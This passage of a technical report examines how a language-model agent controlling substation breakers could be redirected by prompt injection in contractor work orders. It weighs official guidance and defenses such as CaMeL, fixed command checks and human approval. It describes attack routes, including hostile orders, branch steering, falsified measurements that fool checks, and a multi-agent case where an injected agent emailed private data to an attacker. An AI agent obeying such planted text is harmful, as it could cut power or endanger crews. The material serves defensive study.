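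These limits don't restrict an agent on the utility's own servers, because it doesn't connect from outside. But an agent that runs continuously in a vendor's cloud would need the kind of permanent connection that CISA opposed. If the utility opened the connection only for particular jobs, a hostile work order could do harm only during those jobs. The utility could limit an internal agent in a similar way by keeping its write access off until a dispatcher turns it on. Neither arrangement fully prevents an attack, because an agent that saves notes could read a hostile order and act on it later, when its access returns.

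CISA also recommended multi-factor login, preferably with factors that a thief can't easily steal together. This doesn't protect against an agent that is already logged in. A utility could require a dispatcher to enter a code for each of the agent's commands, but the code would then serve as a person's approval of the command rather than as proof of who sent it.

Approved-software lists have a similar gap. CISA thought they suited operator screens and database servers, which rarely change. A list might have stopped Industroyer if the attackers had not disabled the list first. The agent's command tool has to be on the list, so the list can't block misuse of that tool. It helps only if the agent can also write and run its own programs.

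A data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, is the only item in the alert that can block the attack outright. CISA told utilities to enforce "monitoring only" access with diodes and not to rely on read-only settings in software. An agent on the receiving side can see measurements from the substations but has no connection for sending commands, though it can still mislead a dispatcher with bad advice.

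A diode protects the breakers only if the agent is on the side that cannot send data to them. If the utility puts the agent inside the control network and uses a diode to bring in work orders, the diode would keep the agent from leaking data. But a hostile order would still reach the agent, which would still have access to the breakers.

CISA's last recommendation was to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process." Such a plan can't prevent an attack, but it suits a redirected agent well because it doesn't depend on what made the control system unsafe. A utility with an agent would need to add to the plan who may disable the agent's account, how quickly they can do it, and how staff will check breaker positions without relying on the agent's reports.

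### Mandiant's advice after October 2022

Proska and colleagues aimed their recommendations at the control server, where the Ukrainian attacks and a redirected agent have the most in common. Most of the recommendations still do little against the agent:

| Recommendation | Effect on a redirected agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Update the control server to a supported version | None | The agent's tool works on the new version too |
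| Require authentication | None | The agent has a valid login |
| Give each account the fewest permissions it needs | Limits the damage | The agent can't operate equipment outside its permissions |
| Separate the control server from the office network | Depends on the agent | The utility may have made an exception for the agent's connection |
| Make the server's base system read-only and bar outside programs from its programming interface | Blocks an agent that uses that interface | Its commands no longer get through |
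| Collect the server's logs in a central place | Doesn't prevent the attack, but helps recovery | Staff can see which commands the agent sent |
| Watch for new files and unusual use of the server's own tools | Very little | The text arrives in a work-order database, and the agent uses its tool every day |

The official recommendations also call for utilities to ask the makers of other control servers whether their products have similar ways to run commands. An agent could use a forgotten interface like this to bypass the tool the utility meant it to use.

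Limiting the agent's permissions helps most. In Salazar and colleagues' simulated grid, the damage from a captured control room depended heavily on how many devices it could operate. If the agent's account can operate only three feeders, a hostile work order can cut off at most those three.

CISA warned in 2016 against relying on software settings, which include permissions, to stop intruders. In October 2022 the attackers controlled the machine that ran the control server, and they might have changed its settings. If an agent can't change its own permissions, neither can someone who controls only the text of a work order, so software limits are stronger against a redirected agent than against the 2022 attackers. But they offer no protection if the person who controls the work order later breaks into the server, so CISA's advice still applies.

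### The December 2025 principles

The joint principles for AI in OT, written by nine agencies including CISA, address language models and agents directly and list prompt injection among the risks. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because the models are unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

The agencies don't say which decisions in a substation count as safety decisions. Opening a breaker to relieve an overloaded line might not count, but opening one so that a crew can touch the line surely does. Opening breakers for crews is the only job of the agent in the toy network. A utility that followed this recommendation would not give an agent that job, whether or not anyone was trying to redirect the agent.

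The principles also favor having the OT network push data out to the AI system, so that the AI system needs no standing connection inward. For an agent that only gives advice, this blocks the attack in much the same way as a data diode. An agent that operates equipment needs a path for sending commands back in, and a redirected agent would use that same path.

For AI that controls equipment, the agencies advise utilities to limit active control without a human in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the AI updates control logic, they suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or an independent sensor gives a conflicting reading. The agencies don't forbid unsupervised control, and they leave each utility to decide how much is acceptable. A person who must approve each command can stop a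 wrong one only if they recognize that it is wrong.

The agencies want logs to record the AI under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine. If the agent uses the dispatchers' account, staff can't tell its commands from their own, and they can't disable it without locking themselves out. A separate account would let them identify its commands and disable it in minutes, but wouldn't itself stop any commands.

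Even when an agent has a separate identity, investigators need its inputs to tell whose text it was acting on. The agencies also advise utilities to log those inputs. The logs of inputs and commands would have to cover the same period and use matching clocks, or nobody could connect a work order to the command that followed it.

Finally, the principles call for a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger it when the AI's output becomes unsafe or too inaccurate. Such a threshold suits a model that gradually gets worse, but it is less likely to catch an agent that an attacker has redirected, because that agent could carry out 999 work orders perfectly and open the wrong breaker on the next.

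Some utilities may acquire an agent without planning to. The agencies expect manufacturers to sell devices with built-in AI for engineering and modifying control, and some devices already contain AI that may need an internet connection. The agencies advise utilities to demand contracts that disclose AI features and let the operator disable them. Without that disclosure, a utility can't fully list the programs that read outside text.

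Both worked examples in the principles concern predictive maintenance, in which AI forecasts when a machine will need repair. In the monitoring example, the AI has read-only access. The agencies give no comparable example of an agent with write access, the case for which utilities would most need one.

### Low-risk tasks only

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from four other countries went further, writing that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." Taken literally, this rules out an agent that opens breakers. An agent without write access cannot operate equipment, whatever text it receives, so this is the most effective advice in any of these documents. It is also easy to miss, because CISA (2026) announced the guidance with a summary that warned against broad or unrestricted access but left out the restriction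 to low-risk tasks.

The agencies seem to expect that some organizations will use agents for more than low-risk tasks, since the rest of the guidance calls for measures such as requiring a person's approval before any high-impact action and issuing credentials for such actions only when needed. The agencies would probably prefer that organizations not use agents this way, but want those that do to take precautions. The guidance is mainly about office IT, and it refers readers to the December 2025 principles for OT.

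Several of the precautions would fail against a redirected agent because they establish only that the agent is genuine. The agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys, prove its identity again before every privileged action, and show that it is running unmodified code. An agent redirected by a hostile work order passes all these checks. The checks are still worth having because they stop an attacker from impersonating the agent or replacing its software.

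An agent that stops and asks for help when it is uncertain has a related weakness, because a convincing false work order may not make it uncertain.

Other precautions would help:

- The designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and the agent doesn't. Otherwise a hostile order could persuade it that approval is unnecessary.
- Software checks the agent's permissions at every request. If it checks only when the agent starts, the agent may keep access that the utility has since withdrawn.
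- Agents can't change their own privileges or write to the logs, and a person reviews any request to delete a log.
- Organizations classify each action by its likely impact and by whether they can reverse it.

Reversibility matches the grades of write access fairly well. A utility can usually close a breaker again within hours, so it might reasonably rank breaker commands below firmware changes. Breaker commands still aren't low-risk, because the customers who lose power in the meantime may include a hospital, and a crew may be working on the line.

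The agencies suggest splitting the work among agents with separate roles, such as a reader and an "actuator" that takes actions. In the toy network, one agent would read the work orders and another would open the breakers. This blocks the attack only if the contractor can't influence the actuator through the reader, for example through a summary the reader writes. The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy, but the same text might mislead that agent too.

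The guidance recommends a gradual rollout, in which an agent gains access and independence as staff come to understand it. This is a good way to find ordinary mistakes, but a trial without incidents is poor evidence that the agent can withstand attacks, because it may not have faced any. Each new permission also changes what a document the agent already reads could make it do, as Tymshare discovered with its compiler, so the utility would have to review everything the agent reads each time it adds a tool.

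### Zero trust and an authorized agent

"Zero trust" is a security approach in which no user or device gets access just because it is already inside the network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), written with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, applies it to control systems. The guidance is mainly for US government bodies, but any organization with operational technology can use it.

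Zero trust offers limited protection against a redirected agent, because much of it consists of stricter identity checks, which the agent passes. The guide's strongest recommendation for remote access, for example, is a jump host, a well-protected computer that serves as the only entrance for remote users and can record what they do. It would have seriously hindered the intruders of 2015, but an agent inside the control network never goes through it.

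Other parts of the guide cover limits on what an authorized user can do. The guide describes setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller, so that an account could read every measurement but operate only one breaker. Many old devices can't enforce permissions this fine, so the utility would have to enforce them somewhere in front of the device. The guide also advises keeping control systems separate from safety systems. An agent that could reach only the control systems couldn't disable the protection that limits the damage from its mistakes.

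The guide recommends multi-factor authentication for changes to the firmware or logic of critical systems, and notes that physical access often serves as the second factor. Physical access works much better against an agent than an ordinary login code does. If someone has to stand at the relay before it accepts new firmware, no work order can get the agent to replace it remotely. The drawback is that each change requires a site visit.

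CISA also wants configuration changes to go through a formal process, with reviews by engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff and a full backup before and after. This process could catch an agent's harmful relay setting before it reached the relay. It doesn't cover routine breaker operations, which dispatchers have to carry out too quickly for such a review. It would also reduce the speed that companies such as Siemens advertise for their engineering agents, because reviewing a change takes as long as it did when a person wrote it.

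The guide describes two detection methods. Baseline monitoring learns what is normal and flags departures from it. It may miss a redirected agent, because opening breakers is part of the agent's normal work. Specification-based monitoring defines which behaviors are valid and flags everything else. It would catch a command that is never acceptable, but a command to open the wrong breaker may be valid in itself and wrong only because of where the crew is that day.

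John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, doubts that advice like this can have much effect on old equipment. Commenting on a later industry report, he called such recommendations good but 15 or 20 years late (quoted in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Many old systems are hard to replace, and some can't be isolated without serious operational problems. He is right about relays and RTUs, but the argument doesn't extend to agents, because a utility can still decide whether to give a new agent write access.

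### How long could a utility run by hand?

Much of this guidance relies on manual control if everything else fails. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, the OT Cyber Coalition report that Strand was discussing, suggests that most organizations couldn't sustain it for long. It cites a survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The coalition, an industry group, drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations to Congress and the US administration.

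The 15 percent figure comes from the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of industrial cybersecurity, which *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) also reports. Engineers in the survey were less sure than security chiefs that their systems would survive an attack. If the 15 percent includes many security chiefs, the true share may be even lower.

Forty-eight hours is short compared with past recoveries. The Ukrainian distribution companies were still operating breakers by hand more than two months after the 2015 attack. In SANS's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025), nearly 20 percent of incidents took over a month to remediate, but only 40 percent of incidents disrupted operations at all, so a month of remediation doesn't imply a month of manual work. Incidents are also becoming more common. In 2025, 22 percent of organizations reported one in the past year, and Muncaster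 (2026) reports in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* that the latest rise is the largest SANS has recorded in a single year.

The 15 percent figure is only a rough guide to what would happen at a power company, because the survey covered many industries, and running a chemical plant by hand is harder than sending crews to close breakers. "Fully sustain" is also a strict standard. A utility that could keep most customers supplied for two weeks, with slower repairs and tired crews, might correctly have answered no.

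A utility that loses its agent doesn't necessarily lose its control system. If staff can disable the agent's account and still trust the control server, dispatchers can operate the breakers from their screens as before. The utility needs to send crews to the substations only if staff no longer trust the server, or if the agent has damaged the equipment that carries the dispatchers' commands. The survey figure applies to that worse case. Giving the agent few permissions makes it less likely, because the agent can do less to the server.

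A utility can go back to dispatchers only if it has enough of them who are still in practice. The December 2025 principles warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings. Regular shifts without the agent would test those skills more directly. If a utility has cut its control-room staff because the agent does most of the switching, even this easier fallback may not last 48 hours. Nobody seems to have measured this, probably because so few utilities have such an agent.

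### Voluntary advice and binding rules

The December 2025 principles include a disclaimer that they are voluntary and impose no requirements. The agencies also acknowledge that current international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. The law firm Pillsbury calls the principles a useful roadmap but points out that they don't settle practical questions such as how to allocate liability. For example, if a contractor's false work order led a vendor's agent to open a utility's breaker, the contractor, vendor and utility might dispute who should pay.

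The main binding rules in North America are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In the United States, regulators can fine utilities that violate them. The standards cover the bulk power system, which generally means equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, and leave out most local distribution. Of the roughly 30 Kyivoblenergo substations that attackers reached in 2015, 23 operated at 35 kilovolts, below that threshold.

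Within the bulk system, the standards apply to computers whose misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An agent's server that could open transmission breakers would probably qualify. The utility would have to control access to it and keep security logs, with stricter duties at more important sites. At those sites, it must also authorize and document changes to a device's firmware or installed software. This requirement would cover an agent that replaces firmware, but not one that opens a breaker, because that doesn't change the firmware or software.

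The CIP rules on remote access fit an agent less well. At the more important sites, remote users must connect through an intermediate computer with multi-factor authentication. But the standards have defined this access as started by a person and exclude communication between systems, so an agent that connects on its own may be exempt. A separate rule is more useful because it requires utilities at those sites to be able to detect and cut off a vendor's remote connections, including automatic ones. That should cover an agent running in a vendor's cloud.

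IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Depending on the utility's target security level, it calls for the system to identify software as well as people, enforce permissions, and restrict the flow of data between zones. It also calls for checks on the form and content of any input that directly affects control, which arguably includes a work order that leads an agent to open a breaker. No program can reliably check whether a paragraph from a contractor is true, though it is easy to check that a voltage setting is within range.

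The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closest to addressing the attack itself. It classifies AI as high-risk if the system is intended as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. Developers of high-risk systems must design them to record events automatically, to let people oversee and stop them, and to resist outsiders who try to alter their behavior. That last duty would cover prompt injection, though the Act requires only an appropriate level of resistance.

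An agent that opens breakers may not count as a safety component under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could well apply to an agent that disconnects lines for repair crews. But its introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function, so an agent that handles routine switching might not qualify. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until as late as December 2027.

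## What checks can stand between an agent and a substation device?

A utility can use three safeguards that don't depend on its agent recognizing a hostile work order. It can keep outside text away from the model that chooses actions. It can put a command check between the agent and the breaker. This is fixed, non-AI software or hardware that accepts or rejects each proposed write. It can also have a person approve any write the check accepts. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the first two safeguards stopped most attacks but also blocked useful work, and human reviewers missed many harmful requests.

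### How CaMeL separates the plan from the text

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The design uses two language models, with ordinary software between them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it in enough detail to apply it to the toy network. Suppose a dispatcher tells the agent to do the switching for work order 52:

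1. A privileged model sees the dispatcher's request and the tool descriptions, but not the work order. It writes a short program that fetches the order, finds out which line the crew needs dead, looks up that line's breaker and opens it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from the order, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value in a fixed format, such as a line number.
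4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code inspects the labels and allows or denies the call.

A hostile sentence in the order reaches only the quarantined model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that an injection into this kind of two-model design can't add an action, but can make an answer that the plan uses wrong. In the toy network, the wrong line number would open the wrong breaker. A policy could block commands to any breaker that the program looked up from a contractor's text, but then the dispatcher would have to name the breaker, which is part of the work the agent was meant to save.

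Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary widely. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL originally solved 77 percent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. In later reruns, it completed far fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), 0.4 percent of attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed about 40 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 87 percent without a defense.

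Both reruns come from papers that propose rival designs, so the researchers had little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could. Documentation may also matter, because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, and it does badly if nobody has described what each tool returns. Utilities already keep lists of their data points, which might make this less of a problem.

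### Six patterns and their successors

CaMeL is one of several ways to restrict an agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so their six patterns each give up some flexibility.

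| Pattern | Restriction | In the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | A dispatcher types a request, and the model picks a prepared switching routine |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | A hostile order can't add a step but can still change which breaker the plan opens |
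| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | One model per order answers only whether the job needs a dead line |
| Dual model | The model with tools handles outside text only through placeholders | The planner passes on a line number without seeing it |
| Code, then execute | The plan is a full program | CaMeL |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's request once the model has acted on it | Little help, because the hostile text comes from a contractor and not the user |

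A utility that splits the work between a reading agent and an acting agent can lose this protection when one agent passes work to the other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first two agents treated the planted text as data. The coordinating agent then included its summary of the data in a message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

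The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no CaMeL, 0.2 percent with each agent protected separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, so the benchmark is probably too easy to show how much multi-CaMeL would help protect a current model.

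Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how these defenses affected performance on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step tasks about industrial equipment. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

An agent might also work through an operator's existing screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with branches for everything it expects might appear. These agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models, but they were open to an attack called branch steering, in which a false image sends the program down a branch meant for a different situation. A plan that opens a breaker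 "if the line is overloaded" has the same weakness, because anyone who can falsify the load reading can choose the branch.

Separation may achieve little if a single tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style gate on shell commands, which can run any program on a computer, and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. According to the paper, this result applies only to its own adaptation. Still, a tool that opens one named breaker is much easier to restrict than a general connection to the control server.

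### Fixed limits on each command

A command check works only if the agent has no other route to the control server. It can combine several kinds of rule:

- A list of permitted writes names the breakers the agent may operate.
- Value and rate limits set a range for each setpoint and a maximum number of operations per hour.
- Interlocks refuse commands that the grid's present state makes unsafe.
- A power-flow simulation calculates how the load would redistribute after the command, before anything happens on the real grid.

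*NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, recommends also checking high-impact writes against trusted change records, maintenance windows and the devices the job covers. In the toy network, this check would block a command to open a breaker that had no approved outage at that hour, however convincing the work order was. This protects the breaker only if contractors can't edit the outage schedule.

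Small differences in how programmers write these rules greatly change how many attacks get through. Aljumaily and colleagues prepared 33 variants of attacks on an agent's tools, one of which changed a setpoint. A list of permitted tools would have let 27 through. Simple checks on each command's inputs let through 18, stricter checks let through 6, and a check that tied every permission to the user's current task let through 1.

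In a further test of the strictest check, two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 64 and 84 percent of episodes, and the check let through 1.3 and 7.7 percent. In the simulations, most of the attacks that got through were permitted actions with false content, such as a false report, which more checking of inputs would not catch.

Researchers have used a similar arrangement on real laboratory equipment. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent writes instructions for a machine that coats mirrors, and the machine's control software checks each command against the agent's permissions. Nobody has tested this software against deliberate attacks. It also has no model of the coating process, so a recipe can pass every check and still produce a bad mirror.

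### Two transformers

A substation check can include some physics. Suppose two transformers side by side supply a town, and each has a rating of 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA), the unit for a transformer's load. One carries 6 MVA and the other 7. The agent asks to disconnect the first, which would put its load on the second:

6 + 7 = 13 MVA, which is more than 10 MVA

The check blocks the command whether the agent cites a crew in danger, a manager's order or a forged work order, because it uses only the command itself, the measurements and the ratings.

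Later that night the transformers carry 4 and 5 MVA, and the agent asks again:

4 + 5 = 9 MVA, which is less than 10 MVA

The check now passes the request to a dispatcher instead of carrying it out, because the calculation can't determine whether the disconnection is wise. The load could grow by only about 11 percent before the remaining transformer reached its rating. If that transformer failed, the town would lose its whole supply. A dispatcher can look at the forecast for the next few hours and ask whether a crew needs the first transformer disconnected.

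Refusing a command can also do harm. If the first transformer is on fire, leaving it connected is worse than overloading the second for a few minutes. Dispatchers and protective relays must therefore be able to disconnect it without going through the agent's check.

### Tests on simulated grids

*TwinGridShield* applies the same idea to a simulated grid with 14 buses. Before releasing a command, it calculates the resulting power flows and blocks the command if it would overload a line, cut off part of the grid, or leave too many customers without supply. A random generator took the place of a manipulated agent and produced 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. The check blocked all of them, while a filter for suspicious text let 210 through. The median decision took 0.18 milliseconds, so the calculation adds almost no delay on a grid this small.

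The perfect score mainly shows that the software applies its rules correctly, because the check and the test used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe. When the real loads differed from the measured ones by up to 20 percent, the check accepted 5.6 percent of unsafe commands. When the lines' real ratings were 20 percent lower than the recorded ones, it accepted 30 percent. In the transformer example, if the unit could really carry only 8 MVA, a load of 9 MVA would overload it, but the check would still pass the request to the dispatcher.

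An attacker who can falsify measurements can cause this kind of error deliberately. If loads of 6 and 7 MVA appear as 4 and 5, the check calculates 9 MVA instead of 13, and a dispatcher looking at the same readings sees nothing wrong.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* tested checks using 1,654 requests to let solar installations export more power. When an attacker falsified the installations' measurements, a conventional check combining a power-flow simulation with statistical tests for bad data approved 95 percent of unsafe requests.

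A redesigned check approved 3.1 percent of the requests. It took independent readings from up to four customers' electricity meters and added the voltage rise the simulation predicted. If the total was within the limit, the check carried out at most half of the request to see whether the grid responded as expected.

The redesigned check rejected 22 percent of safe requests in normal operation, compared with 3 percent for the conventional one. The test was harsh because every safe request came within 1 percent of the voltage limit, where small meter errors matter most. Reading the meters on demand takes minutes, which is acceptable for planned maintenance but too slow for an emergency. Widening the conventional check's safety margin to 1 percent was not a substitute, because it then rejected every safe request and still approved 22 percent of the unsafe ones.

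How a check uses independent readings matters as much as having them. The check let through 8 percent of unsafe requests when it used readings from the same four meters directly, compared with 32 percent when those readings were fed into the general estimate of the grid's state. Both methods were set to reject about the same share of safe requests. An attacker who adapted to the redesigned check at first got 87 percent of unsafe requests through by making the simulation underestimate the rise in voltage. After a correction, adapted attacks succeeded 20 percent of the time. That figure is a better guide than 3.1 percent to how the check would perform against a determined attacker.

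Making this check compulsory protects against an agent that stops being careful. Two Claude models used the check in at least 93 percent of episodes when it was an optional tool, and making it compulsory did not reduce their violations. A simple script that never checked anything carried out all 52 unsafe requests under false data when the check was optional. It carried out none of them when the check was compulsory, but it couldn't carry out any safe requests either.

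The check also has to be outside the agent. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), the validator is itself one of the system's agents.

### Harmful sequences and relay settings

Two commands can each be safe alone but harmful together. Suppose the two transformers carry 4 and 5 MVA, and the agent asks to disconnect one of them and to move 3 MVA of load from a neighboring substation onto this one. The disconnection alone leaves 9 MVA on one transformer, and the transfer alone leaves 12 MVA shared between two. If the check evaluates each request before either takes effect, it finds no violation, and one transformer ends up carrying 12 MVA.

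Releasing one command at a time and waiting for new measurements would prevent this. An agent could still raise a setpoint gradually by repeating a permitted increase, so the check should also limit the total change. *TwinGridShield* has been tested only on single commands.

Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check the order of steps within a plan. Before any tool runs, their software maps every path the plan's program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. A utility could use it to block any plan that disconnects a second transformer before the first is back in service. It examines one plan at a time, so separate work orders would need a check that keeps a record of earlier commands. The tests covered office and security work, not power grids.

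Changes to relay settings are the hardest writes to check, because they don't alter the normal flow of power. Suppose a feeder normally carries 300 amperes and its relay trips at 600. If an agent raises the threshold to 6,000, a power-flow simulation still shows 300 amperes and no violation, but a fault that draws 3,000 amperes no longer trips the relay. Catching this would require simulating faults at many places and working out which relays would trip and in what order. Restricting the threshold to a permitted range would stop a setting of 6,000 amperes, but it might miss a smaller change that still delays the relay too long.

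Protective relays should therefore stay outside the agent's write access. They also limit the damage when other safeguards fail. If false measurements led to a disconnection that left 13 MVA on one transformer, a relay could switch it off before it was damaged. The town would lose power, but the transformer would still work. An agent that could both operate breakers and change relay settings could cause the overload and remove the protection against it, much as the 2016 attackers tried to disable relays after opening breakers.

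A second AI reviewer would not give the same independence. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* cites an experiment in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated.

Keeping relays out of the agent's reach is complicated because the same IED may both operate a breaker and protect the line. In that case, the check should forward only breaker commands, and the IED should reject settings changes that arrive from the agent's side. The agent can still draft new settings for an engineer to test and load.

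### How carefully do people approve requests?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of human approval. In it, 1,053 programmers, paid as testers, worked with a coding agent that asked permission to run commands, and the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

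Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with that classifier. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, so dispatchers would probably do better than 13.6 percent. The decline over a session is more worrying for a utility, because an agent that handles hundreds of routine requests creates the same conditions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

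People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and spent about 142 seconds in total, or 8 seconds per decision. Participants who set standing rules in advance blocked only about 40 percent, mostly because they chose "ask me" and then approved the request when it came. The plain-language descriptions may explain some of the difference from Anthropic's result, but the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

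Experts can also defer too readily to a machine, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. An agent that has handled hundreds of work orders correctly would build trust in the same way.

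The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work. A display that requires one click to approve an agent's action but a written explanation to reject it would therefore encourage bad approvals.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. This is some reason to hope that dispatchers would be less prone to it, though the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work. No published study seems to have tested how grid operators approve an agent's commands. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision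 support in transmission control rooms as still at a very early stage.

### What the approver needs to see

Many approval requests give people too little information to judge them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most requests in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had turned on automatic approval and 31 in which the request showed a command but not its effect.

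For the transformers at 4 and 5 MVA, a useful display would show the equipment on the grid diagram, the 9 MVA that the check calculated, and the time of the latest measurements. It would take these directly from the control server and the check, because a manipulated agent could write a reassuring summary. It would also show the contractor's original work order and the matching entry in the outage schedule. The dispatcher would need a reading from a separate meter to guard against false measurements, and could phone the crew to confirm that the job is real.

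Human approval also needs a limit on repeated requests. If a reviewer has a 90 percent chance of catching each harmful request, independently of the others, the chance of approving at least one of 25 is about 93 percent. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, human approval with no fixed check behind it failed almost completely against an agent that kept asking. They recommend a cap on requests, after which the software automatically denies any more.

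People may judge a whole plan more carefully than a series of single commands. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, though some of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety. A dispatcher could review the night's switching plan alongside its calculated effects and approve it once, and the command check could then refuse anything outside the plan. Any change during the night would need a new approval, so the agent would be less able to adapt.
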